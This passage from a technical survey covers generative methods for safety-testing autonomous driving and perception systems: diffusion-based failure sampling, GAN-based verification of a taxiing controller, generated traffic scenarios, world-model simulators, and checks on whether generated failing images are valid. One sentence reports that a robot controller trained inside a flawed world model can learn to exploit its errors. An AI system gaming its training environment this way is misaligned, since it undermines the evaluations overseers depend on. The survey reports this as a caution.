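*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a car crossing a four-way intersection in HighwayEnv, a traffic simulator. The car arrives from the south, and a second car arrives from the south, north, west or east. At each of 23 steps, the first car measures the second car's relative position and velocity and sets its own acceleration. It never leaves its planned path. Each measurement is four numbers rather than an image, so a sequence of sensor errors $\epsilon$ has $23 \times 4 = 92$ numbers.

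The tester wants errors that cause a collision and that a sensor might plausibly make. For a starting state $s_0$, which gives the cars' relative position and velocity, the target distribution is

$$p(\epsilon \mid \rho = 0, s_0) \;\propto\; p(\rho = 0 \mid s_0, \epsilon)\; p(\epsilon).$$

The first factor is the chance that these errors lead to a collision. It can lie between 0 and 1 because the second car's behaviour and both cars' destinations are partly random. The second factor is the probability of the errors themselves, which Wang and colleagues model as Gaussian noise. Without this factor, the search could pick enormous errors that no sensor would make.

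This distribution has no known formula, so the researchers train a diffusion model to sample from it. The model produces a sequence of sensor errors. At each denoising step, the network also receives the starting state and a robustness threshold, which specifies how close the cars should come, with 0 meaning a collision.

Training such a model normally takes many examples of collisions, and here they are extremely rare. Wang and colleagues therefore train in rounds.

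1. Draw starting states and sensor errors at random, run the simulations and record the robustness of each run. Train the model on all of them, and set a cutoff that only the lowest tenth of the robustness values fall below.
2. Draw new starting states. For each one, ask the model for errors with a threshold chosen at random between 0 and the cutoff.
3. Run the simulations, add the results to the data set and reset the cutoff to the lowest tenth of the new runs.
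4. Train the model on every run so far that falls below the cutoff.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the cutoff reaches 0 or stops changing.

In a made-up example, the cutoff might fall from 10 metres to 6, then 2, then 0. The model first learns which errors bring the cars a little closer together, then builds on those until it produces collisions. It needs no crash records or access to the driving system's internals.

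The results depend heavily on the noise model $p(\epsilon)$. Wang and colleagues chose the amount of noise to give a reasonable number of failures, rather than measuring it on a real sensor. They also assume that the errors at different steps are independent. A real detector that misjudges a distance in one image will often misjudge it in the next, because the glare or rain that caused the error is still there. Assuming independence therefore makes a long run of similar errors look far less likely than it is. Engineers could use a better noise model, but they would first have to record how a real detector's errors at one step relate to its errors at the next.

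### Results for the four directions

To estimate the true distribution of collisions, Wang and colleagues also ran simulations with purely random errors (Monte Carlo simulation) for three weeks on a computer cluster. With the second car coming from the south, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions. The team compared the diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a Gaussian distribution to the errors in the runs closest to failure and draws new errors from it.

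Two of their measures compare the generated collisions with the Monte Carlo ones. Around each of the $N$ Monte Carlo collisions, imagine a ball just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the others. If $n_j$ is the number of balls that contain generated collision $j$, and there are $M$ generated collisions, then

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} n_j, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{balls containing at least one generated collision}}{N}.$$

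Density is high when the generated collisions resemble common real ones, and it can exceed 1 if the generated collisions are concentrated in the most common kinds. Coverage, here the share of known failures that the model reaches, is low when the model misses whole kinds of collision.

| Second car from | Monte Carlo collisions | Method | Generated runs that crash | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
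| South | 1,028 in 707.2 million | Diffusion | 21.34% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
| North | 1,892 in 2.5 million | Diffusion | 0.48% | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| | | Cross-entropy | 1.30% | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| West | 1,083 in 50 million | Diffusion | 0.94% | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| | | Cross-entropy | 0.69% | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| East | 1,017 in 11 million | Diffusion | 1.60% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| | | Cross-entropy | 1.38% | 0.64 | 0.38 |

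The diffusion model performed best from the south, where its errors caused a collision in more than a fifth of runs. Random errors cause one there about 1.5 times in a million runs, and the cross-entropy method found none. The diffusion model did much worse from the other directions. From the north, only 0.48% of its runs ended in a collision, which is about six times the random rate but well below the cross-entropy method's 1.30%. From the west, coverage was 0.43, so more than half of the known collisions had no generated collision nearby.

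Wang and colleagues attribute the low crash rates partly to variety, since a model that generates many kinds of failure will include some less reliable ones. Another likely reason is that the model controls only the sensor errors. If the second car happens to turn off the road, even well-chosen errors won't cause a crash.

Density and coverage also require a reference set, which took about 770 million simulations in this study. A tester who can run that many simulations has little need for a diffusion model. Without the reference set, a tester could not tell that more than half of the collisions from the west were missing. The percentages in the table do not estimate how often the car would crash in service, which requires a separate calculation.

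### The method's predecessor and a planner built on it

The training in rounds comes from diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), a method developed for systems with one fixed starting state. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiFS and tests it on five problems, from a two-dimensional toy example to the system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. In the F-16 problem, the aircraft starts at 600 feet with its nose 30 degrees down, and DiFS generates errors in six measurements at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 numbers in all. In another problem, a simulated lunar lander fails if it touches down outside its pad.

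The DiFS paper also compares its method with adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning agent chooses a disturbance at each step and learns to cause likely failures.

| Problem | Method | Generated runs that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
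| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |

For the lander, adaptive stress testing produced a larger share of failing runs than DiFS, but its coverage of 0.03 shows that it kept producing almost the same failure. DiFS reached most of the known failures. Comparing the two methods only by their share of failing runs would therefore favor the one that covered fewer of the known failures.

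The lander's failures fell into two groups, and Delecki and colleagues trace both to roughly constant offsets in the measured position and orientation, which make the lander drift. The noise model treated the error at each step as independent, which makes persistent offsets unlikely, so the true failure probability of such a system could be much higher than the one in 1.8 million that Monte Carlo simulation gave for the lander.

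Their timings also help to show when a diffusion model is worth training. Monte Carlo simulation of the lander would have taken 520 days on a single processor core, whereas DiFS had a budget of 100,000 simulations. Their intersection problem, which uses the same simulator as the later study, took about 0.06 seconds per run. At that speed, random simulation would need about 480 days to find 1,000 collisions from the south, while the diffusion model took 16 hours to train. For collisions from the north, random simulation would need only about 22 hours, while the diffusion model took 90 hours to train. Random testing is therefore the better choice when failures are fairly common and the simulator is fast. A slower simulator would favour the diffusion model because it needs fewer runs.

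Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, use the generated failures to help the car drive. The original model takes 1,000 denoising steps, so they trained a copy that needs only one, which cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28. The copy's samples are much less varied for some directions. For collisions from the north, coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20. Each direction has its own model because a single model for all four had learned mostly the collisions from the north, which are the most common, and missed the rest.

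At each step, their planner generates 200 sequences of sensor errors, simulates them and keeps the 40 that bring the cars closest together. It then chooses accelerations that keep the car as far as possible from everywhere the second car might be in those 40 runs. Close to the intersection, where the model no longer works, the planner reuses the last set of failures. In 130,000 simulations each, the planner had 11 collisions and the original controller had 29, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. However, both controllers failed to reach their destination in time in about 86% of runs, so neither would be very useful for driving. The second car also followed the same driving model in training and in the test, so the planner may do worse against drivers who behave differently.

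### Replacing the camera with a GAN to prove safety

Sampling can find collisions but cannot prove that there are none. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, attempt such a proof for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network looks at images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, $p$, and its heading error, $\theta$. The steering angle is then

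$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta.$$

Software can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given region. That region is hard to define for camera images. Even when each image is shrunk to 128 pixels, nobody can specify which combinations of pixel values look like a runway.

Katz and colleagues use a GAN to define the set of images that the camera might capture. Its generator takes the state $(p, \theta)$ and two latent numbers $z$ and produces one such image. The latent numbers account for other differences between images, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the control network gives a single network that maps these four numbers to a steering angle. The proof then has four steps.

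1. Divide the possible values of $p$ and $\theta$ into $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any allowed $z$ can produce.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next with steering angles in that range.
4. Mark the cells beyond the runway's edges as unsafe, then mark every cell from which the aircraft could eventually reach one of them.

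The unmarked cells are proven safe. The marked ones are inconclusive, because the calculation overestimates where the aircraft can go. On the runway, the inconclusive cells are those near an edge with the aircraft pointing outward. The proof covers starting positions across the width of the runway if the heading error is fairly small. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

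The guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce. It also applies to the real aircraft if the steering angle for each real image lies within the range calculated for its cell and the aircraft moves as the equations predict. A generator that could produce everything the camera might see would meet the first requirement, but the generator does not have to reproduce each image exactly. Engineers could test the steering angles on recorded images, although that would not cover conditions they had not recorded.

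Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could make. In the worst match, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off. The same measurement revealed mode collapse in a second generator, which produced only views between the dashes. A small distance is encouraging but not proof, because a neural network can react strongly to small changes in an image. The team also narrowed the range of each latent number from ±1 to ±0.8, because images near the limits contained visible flaws. This removed unrealistic images from the proof and may have removed some realistic ones too, though their measurement showed no significant loss.

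All 10,000 training images come from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator, and Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), by Cai, Fan and Bak, notes that the original images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, and Katz and colleagues reduced them to grey images of 8 by 16 pixels to make the proof feasible.

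Cai, Fan and Bak also applied the approach to a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, but for 38% of the starting conditions they could not determine whether the car was safe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett have since settled all of these cases for the same GAN in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). They divided the car's starting distance and speed into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Simple random sampling found most of the failures, and nearly all the effort went into proving the remaining cells safe.

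They also built a smaller generator whose latent numbers are physical quantities, such as the lighting. This makes the guarantee easier to interpret, because a range of light levels can be compared with an ODD, while a range of latent values in the taxiing GAN has no clear meaning. The new generator reproduced unseen images more accurately than the GAN did, and they have used it to settle over 80% of the cells for colour images. But it learned from simulated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera.

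A more accurate perception network can also make safety harder to prove. In ten hours of computing, researchers proved 120 cells safe for a small network, but only 10 for a larger network of a different design that judged distances more than twice as accurately. Engineers may therefore have to choose between a component that performs better and one that is easier to verify.

### Generating the behaviour of other road users

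As well as sensor errors, a tester can generate events around the car, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* covers 91 studies, most of which generate events like these. Some use a language model to write a scenario as simulator code, while others train a diffusion model, GAN or VAE to produce the vehicles' paths directly.

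Language models make many errors that are easy to catch. They call functions that don't exist, put the wrong number of lanes on a road or add traffic lights that nobody requested. One failed to recognise "a car in front does not move" as a description of a blocked road. They also tend to generate common situations and handle small numerical changes poorly, which is a problem when a tester wants to know exactly how late another car can cut in before a collision becomes unavoidable. One study's method therefore switches to random changes once a scenario seems close to a failure.

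Faults in a generated scenario are more dangerous when the scenario still runs normally, because they can be mistaken for failures of the driving system. In one diffusion study, the adversarial vehicle sometimes hit a third car before it reached the car under test, and in other runs the car under test crashed without being at fault. VAEs without physical constraints can produce paths that no vehicle could follow. Another model did worse on scenes with cyclists, who are among the road users most at risk but were rare in its training data.

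The studies also treat a low collision rate as a sign of realism, because real traffic seldom crashes, but a high rate as a sign of an effective test, because the aim is to make the system fail. The number of collisions alone can't show whether the driving system is weak or the scenario is unrealistic. Two of the studies check whether the car had any plausible way to avoid the collision. If it had none, the scenario reveals little about the system.

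### Simulators that generate what the cameras see

Generated paths are enough to test a planner that receives the positions of other vehicles as numbers, but a system that drives from camera images needs new images after every action. In open-loop testing, the system receives images from a recorded drive, and the tester compares its planned path with what the human driver did. The recording doesn't change if the system steers the wrong way. In closed-loop testing, the images respond to the system's actions, and testers count collisions, rule violations and departures from the road, as *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for driving systems that plan with diffusion models and similar generators.

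AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, reconstructs real drives in three dimensions. At every step, it renders the camera images from the car's current position, so small steering errors can build up as they would on a road. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), it uses a separate map and ground surface to determine whether the car has crashed or left its lane. Flaws in the images can therefore mislead the driving system, but they don't affect the checks for crashes and lane departures.

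The reconstructions are reliable only close to the original route. *Argus* (2026) notes that AlpaSim keeps the car within four metres of the recorded path on either side, and that its scenes last only about 20 seconds in one collection and 5.5 in another. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so if the car brakes earlier than the original driver did, a vehicle behind may run into it. A tester would have to discard such a collision.

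A world model is a generative model that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's action, so it does not depend on a recorded route. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that replaces AlpaSim's usual renderer. Speed is still a limitation. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports four frames per second for a set of seven cameras on two graphics processors, while SMIRK's single camera takes ten frames per second.

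World models can also break the laws of physics. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists objects that vanish, jump from place to place or pass through one another, and warns that a robot controller trained inside such a model can learn to exploit its errors. A search for failures carries a similar risk because it keeps the runs with the lowest robustness scores, and a car that appears from nowhere will produce a very low score.

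Several papers from 2026 measure different aspects of how closely these simulators match reality. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) ran a driving system through 288 difficult six-second scenarios, then compared the time to collision, acceleration and relative speed of 1,715 surrounding vehicles with those in recorded traffic. This comparison tests whether the other vehicles behave realistically, but not whether the driving system fails in the same situations as it would on a road.

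*WorldFailBench* (2026) comes closer to that question, though for robots that handle objects. It compares seven world models with conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. A world model could agree with these references on how often a robot succeeded and still be wrong about why it failed, at what stage, or under which conditions success turned into failure. Testers looking for failure modes need those details.

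The evidence from companies is weaker. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that a driving system had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios after further training in the carmaker's world model. The tests also took place in simulation, so they don't show how the system would perform on a road.

*X-World 1.6* (2026) uses its model to reproduce known failures. Its developers start the simulation from a recording made shortly before the failure, so that the driving system has time to react, and check whether it happens again. They also trained a driving system in the model, and their road testers noticed an improvement, but the paper gives no figures from the road. *HorizonDrive* (2026) presents its model as practical for closed-loop evaluation, based on example images in which the road and traffic stay coherent.

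A simulator that matches road tests well overall could still be wrong about the situations that matter most. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends reporting rare events separately, because ordinary city driving is a weak test. Conventional simulators can also be wrong. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), they can give different results for the same driver-assistance system, so a collision in one simulator needs further investigation before it counts as a confirmed failure of the car.

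## Checking whether generated failures are valid and occur with real inputs

Every search described so far returns inputs on which the component appears to fail. Before engineers retrain the component or cite the result in an assurance case, they need to answer four questions about each input:

- Can people recognise it as a member of the task's domain?
- Is the answer that the tester assumed still correct?
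- Could it arise within the ODD?
- Does the component also fail on real inputs of the same kind?

An image can pass some of these checks and fail others. For SMIRK, a clear image of a pedestrian at night passes the first two checks but not the third. A detector failure on a clear daytime image can also be misleading, because the detector may be reacting to a faint texture that the generator adds and no camera produces.

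### How many misclassified images people confirm

Maryam and colleagues recruited 364 people to judge the images from their genetic search. The researchers had run the search with three families of generator on five tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas. Two people looked at each misclassified image, and each person either picked the class it showed or said it showed none. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed an attention check.

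In the CIFAR-10 results for the larger step size, the GAN produced 100 starting images, and the classifier gave the expected answer for 69. The search started only from those 69 and turned all of them into misclassified images. Of these, 22 were valid, meaning that both assessors recognised a CIFAR-10 class in them, and only 5 still showed the class that the search had assumed. The diffusion model did much better, with 87 misclassified images, of which 54 were valid and 37 still showed the assumed class. The paper's text reports this advantage as up to 32 times, but 37 against 5 is about seven times.

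The validity figures depend on how the researchers treated disagreements. They counted an image as valid only if both assessors recognised a class in it, but kept images on which the assessors disagreed in the total. This gives $22/69 = 32\%$ for the GAN, which is best read as the share that both assessors confirmed. The other 47 images are a mixture of images that both rejected and images on which they disagreed. If 30 of them were disagreements, for example, excluding those would leave 22 valid images out of 39, or 56%.

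The number of preserved labels may also understate the classifier's errors. Suppose the search started from an image of a cat, people see a dog in the generated image, and the classifier predicts "frog". The classifier is still wrong, even though the correct label has changed. It could have made errors of this kind on some of the 17 valid GAN images that lost their label.

The table gives the results for all five tasks at the larger step size. Each cell lists the misclassified images, those people confirmed as valid, and the valid images that also kept their label.

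| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The searches produced 1,104 misclassified images in total, and people confirmed the validity and label of 363, about a third. The diffusion model was the best choice for photographs and the worst for digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that a model first trained on colour pictures adapts poorly to small grey ones.

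Larger steps did no clear harm overall, but the diffusion model's house-number images look like an exception. The smaller step produced fewer misclassified images (66 rather than 95), yet 15 of them were valid and kept their label, compared with 4 for the larger step.

### Recognisable images with the wrong label

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found that many generated images remain recognisable but no longer match their original label. They define a valid input as one that a human expert can confidently give a label from the task's domain. They compared five test generators with the help of 220 assessors. Of the house-number images that Sinvad generated by searching a latent space, 90% were valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit. Averaged over the five tools, 38% of the valid house-number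 images kept their label.

These percentages are not comparable with those of Maryam and colleagues, because Riccio and Tonella calculated them using only the images on which the assessors agreed. For example, they report that 61% of the house numbers from DeepJanus were valid, which is 46 of the 76 images on which the assessors agreed. As a share of all 100 images the tool generated, it is 46%.

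Tools that alter individual pixels kept the label more often on some tasks. All the MNIST digits from one such tool, DLFuzz, were valid, and 99% kept their label. But Riccio and Tonella point out that a real camera would seldom produce this kind of pixel noise unless it was faulty. So a valid, correctly labelled image can still reveal little about how the component will behave in its ODD.

For components that do more than classify, people may also disagree about what the correct answer is. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, generated images of snowy streets from maps that label every pixel of an ordinary street. An area labelled "pavement" in the map may show only snow in the new image. The annotators of one real data set checked pictures of the same place without snow to see what lay underneath, so a component that outputs "pavement" would be correct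 by their rules but wrong under a rule to label only what is visible. Testers therefore have to settle the labelling rules before they count failures.

### Comparing the scene with the ODD

To decide whether a scene could arise in the ODD, an engineer has to list the conditions in the image and compare them with the ODD's parameters and the relations between those parameters. The prompt is an incomplete list because generators add things that nobody requested. If the image shows a condition that the ODD doesn't mention, the answer depends on whether the ODD's definition is restrictive or permissive.

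Realism is separate from validity. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered picture of a dog, which people may still recognise as an animal although it looks extremely unrealistic. The component may also have trouble with a real photograph of the same scene, so an odd-looking image doesn't prove that the failure is false, but it does make comparison with real inputs more important.

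### Automatic checks can reject rare inputs

People cannot inspect every image from a large search, so several tools try to predict whether an image is valid. A common method uses a VAE trained on the same data as the component. The program compares an image $x$ with the VAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and rejects the image if the error

$$r(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The idea is that a VAE reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. A tool called SelfOracle sets the threshold from the errors on the training images, so that

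$$\Pr\,[\,r(x) > \tau\,] = \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary images that the tester is willing to lose. Riccio and Tonella set it to 0.01%, or one image in 10,000.

This limit applies only to the average over the training data. If one training image in 50,000 shows a pedestrian in a snowstorm, the check could reject every such image and still stay within its limit. Conditions missing from the training data don't affect the threshold. The check may therefore discard the failures that testers most want to find.

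Automated validity checks disagreed with human judgments in Riccio and Tonella's experiments. DeepJanus redraws digits as black-and-white outlines, which look nothing like photographs of house numbers. People judged 61% of them valid, but SelfOracle accepted only 1% and a similar tool, DAIV, accepted none. On MNIST, another image generator, DeepXplore, often left digits on a background that wasn't fully black. People considered 75 of these images valid and 18 invalid. DAIV rejected 65 of the valid images and accepted all the invalid ones.

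On ImageNet, the two checks had the opposite problem and accepted every image, including four Sinvad images in which people saw no real object. The VAEs had learned so many textures and edges from the varied ImageNet photographs that they could reconstruct almost any picture, even an incoherent one.

### Learning validity from human judgements

In *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues instead train a validator on human assessors' judgements of misclassified images from the same five test generators. They start with VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, replace its last layer with one that predicts "valid" or "invalid", and train only the new part. Where one kind of example is scarce, they add slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies that the classifier under test still gets wrong.

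The table shows how often each validator agreed with people on images held out of training. DeepSVDD measures how far an image lies from the training images in a network's feature space. GPT-5.1, a language model that accepts images, received only a written definition of validity. The last row is calculated from Riccio and Tonella's counts, which cover the same MNIST and SVHN images.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
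|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepting every image | 96.0% | 80.9% | – |

DeepNaqqal agrees with people more often than any other validator. But most of the images are valid, so a program that accepted everything would score nearly as well on MNIST and only five points lower on SVHN. The ImageNet scores may also be high because most images are valid, since DAIV scores 94.7% there and accepted every ImageNet image in the earlier study. Testers would learn more from the share of invalid images that the validator catches, since those are the images they want to remove.

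DeepNaqqal is less accurate on images from new generators. When the researchers left one generator out of training and tested on that generator's images, accuracy fell to 73.7% for DeepJanus on house numbers and 77.3% for Sinvad on ImageNet. Average accuracy on house numbers across the five generators was 81.9%, while accepting every image would have given about 81%. A team with a new generator should therefore collect some human judgements on its images before relying on the validator.

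None of the five generators was a diffusion model, and the images for each task all started from one class, either the digit 5 or pizza. DeepNaqqal also predicts only validity, so someone still has to check the label. The CLIP filter used in text searches checks whether an image's content matches the prompt, but it also makes errors.

Another option is to send only the doubtful cases to people. *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs* (Ghobari, 2024) trains a classifier to predict whether an alteration to an image is acceptable, using several measures of similarity between the altered image and its original. When the classifier's confidence is low, a person decides, and the classifier learns from the answer. On photographs of power-grid equipment with added fog, rain or snow, the method reached 96% accuracy when people checked 20% of the images and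 98% when they checked 40%. On a public set of small photographs, people had to check 50% and 70% of the images to reach the same accuracies. The method needs an original for comparison, so it suits edited photographs better than images generated from noise.

### Retrieving real images of the same kind

Once people have confirmed that a generated image is valid and correctly labelled, testers can look for real photographs that resemble it. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) did this on a large scale for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They looked for images in which a model reports an object that isn't there.

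For each object, a language model writes 50 prompts for scenes that might cause this error. A diffusion model turns each prompt into an image $q(C)$, where $C$ is the vector that steers the generator. The program then adjusts $C$ to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}\big(\text{yes} \mid q(C)\big) - \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\big).$$

The first term falls as the model's confidence that the object is present increases. The second rises if a separate detector finds the object, which stops the search from just adding the object to the image.

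The program then uses each finished image as a query to retrieve the 20 most similar pictures from a very large collection of web images. It discards any in which the detector finds the object and keeps those for which the model still answers "yes". For each remaining picture, it retrieves 50 similar pictures to see whether the error recurs, then removes near duplicates and groups the results.

For the model PaliGemma and 380 kinds of object, the generated queries led to about 222,000 real images in 3,895 groups, while using the written prompts directly led to about 99,000 images in 1,892 groups. The generated queries also revealed stranger errors, such as leopards reported in photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues checked ten images for each object by hand. The object was present in 5.2% of these images and the answer was debatable in 7.8%, so about 87% were clear errors.

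Retrieval works only if somebody has photographed the condition. Augustin and colleagues note that even their collection contains too few examples of some scenes to show that an error is systematic. This is a bigger problem for driving teams, who would have to search their own recordings, which may include very few scenes at night or with glare. A retrieved image may also cause an error for a different reason, since it is matched to the query only by CLIP similarity. Testers should also count the similar images that the component handles correctly, as Metzen and colleagues did with their 16 real photographs of minivans.

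### Staging the scene

If no suitable recording exists, testers can sometimes build the scene with real objects. *3DB* (2021) describes a test of this kind, though its scenes were rendered from three-dimensional models rather than by a generative model. The researchers used objects and a room for which they had digital copies. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that an image classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then arranged the real objects in the same positions and photographed them, using a phone app to help match the camera's view.

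The classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both in 85% of cases. This is a strong result. Half the renderings were failures, so agreement would have been only 50% if the classifier had been right on every photograph. Agreement was higher for simple objects such as a bowl or a mug than for metallic ones such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to render.

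Simulation matches reality less closely for whole driving systems. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports track tests of a self-driving car in scenarios chosen by simulation. In two scenarios that were unsafe in the simulator, the car behaved unsafely in five of eight track runs and hit the test pedestrian in one of them. When the simulator had predicted a safe or marginally safe run, the car was safe on the track 93.3% of the time. The simulator therefore gave useful warnings, but a tester who saw only the other three of the eight runs would have found no problem.

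The distances also varied a lot. In one scenario, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian on the track, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres across runs. One safe run on a track is therefore weak evidence that a simulated failure was false. Testers also cannot produce fog or low sun on demand.

### Comparing failures on paired real and synthetic data

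Engineers can also measure how well a generator's failures match real ones in general, then use the result to decide how much to trust new failures from it. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) started with 500 real street images whose pixels people had labelled. They used a GAN to make a synthetic image from each set of labels, so each real image and its synthetic partner had the same layout and the same correct labels. They then ran the same segmentation network on both sets of images.

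The scores for real images and their synthetic partners had a correlation of 0.40. For a second set of 15,000 pairs, labelled by another network, it was 0.46. The synthetic scores therefore account for only 16–21% of the variation in the real ones (the square of the correlation), so a bad result on one synthetic image is a poor predictor of a bad result on its real partner. The correlations for cars and people were higher, at about 0.7, so for these the synthetic scores account for roughly half the variation.

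Rosenzweig and colleagues also compared the kinds of error the segmentation network made on real and synthetic inputs. Some occurred with both, particularly for large areas such as roads and pavements, but others did not. They trained a simple set of rules to tell from the network's output whether its input was real or synthetic. The rules did this easily, and did even better on average when they used only the errors. Comparing only overall scores would miss this difference.

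Loiseau and colleagues tested whether generated images rank networks in the same order as real images do, and their result was more encouraging. They tested 40 segmentation networks trained on the Cityscapes street photographs, using generated and real images of five unfamiliar conditions. They trained the generator's layout control only on Cityscapes and used prompts to add the night, weather or Indian setting. The table gives the correlation between the networks' scores on generated and real images.

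| | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| All classes, the larger SDXL | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| People only, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Riders only, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The benefit is clearest at night, where the networks' scores on ordinary Cityscapes images correlated less than half as strongly with their real night scores as their scores on generated images did. In fog, the Cityscapes scores did as well as scores on the smaller generator's images (correlations of 0.78 and 0.77). About 500 generated images were enough for a stable result. A team could therefore use generated night scenes to choose between networks before it has collected any real ones.

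But a correlation between networks doesn't show that any particular failure is real. All 40 networks could rank identically on two sets of images even if each network failed on pedestrians in one set and on road signs in the other. The correlations for single classes are much weaker, especially for people riding bicycles or motorcycles, who matter a great deal for safety. The chest X-ray results by Stammel and colleagues also compare classifiers, so they have the same limitation.

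In another experiment, Loiseau and colleagues painted unfamiliar objects, such as armchairs and zebras, into street photographs and measured how uncertain the networks became. As a useful control, they also painted in ordinary cars by the same method. The networks responded to these much as they did to real cars, so the painting process was probably not causing the uncertainty. The results also matched those for real unfamiliar objects better when the researchers used only 656 realistic pictures, selected by people, than when they used all 23,040.

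### Newer generators have not closed the gap

Generated images that look better do not necessarily match real images more closely. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an experiment that used modern generators to recreate 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. People found it hard to tell the copies from the originals, but a neural network could do so very easily. For classifiers trained on synthetic images, the error on other synthetic images only roughly indicated whether the error on real images would be high or low.

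In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a classifier trained on images from the generator Flux-dev was right on 95.5% of new images from Flux-dev but only 19.3% of real photographs. If developers have added generated images to a component's training data, a test with the same generator could therefore make the component look far better than it is, so testers should use a different generator.

Tests on synthetic images can also overstate how often a model fails on real ones. *What's in Common?* (2025) reports that models that handle both images and text generally did worse on synthetic scenes than on real ones. The synthetic scenes had unusual backgrounds and proportions, such as a rubber duck as large as a remote control, which may explain the difference. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists other differences between synthetic and real images, including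 sensor characteristics. A general-purpose image generator does not reproduce the noise and lens effects of the particular camera on a car.

These newer studies mostly concern training or average scores, and none pairs individual failures as Rosenzweig and colleagues did. Their GAN dates from 2018, so a current generator might do better, but a team would have to repeat the paired measurement to find out. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) give an example of formal reasoning about how synthetic and real outcomes align, which they call only a first step towards statistically sound safety claims.

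### Accepting, rejecting or holding a failure

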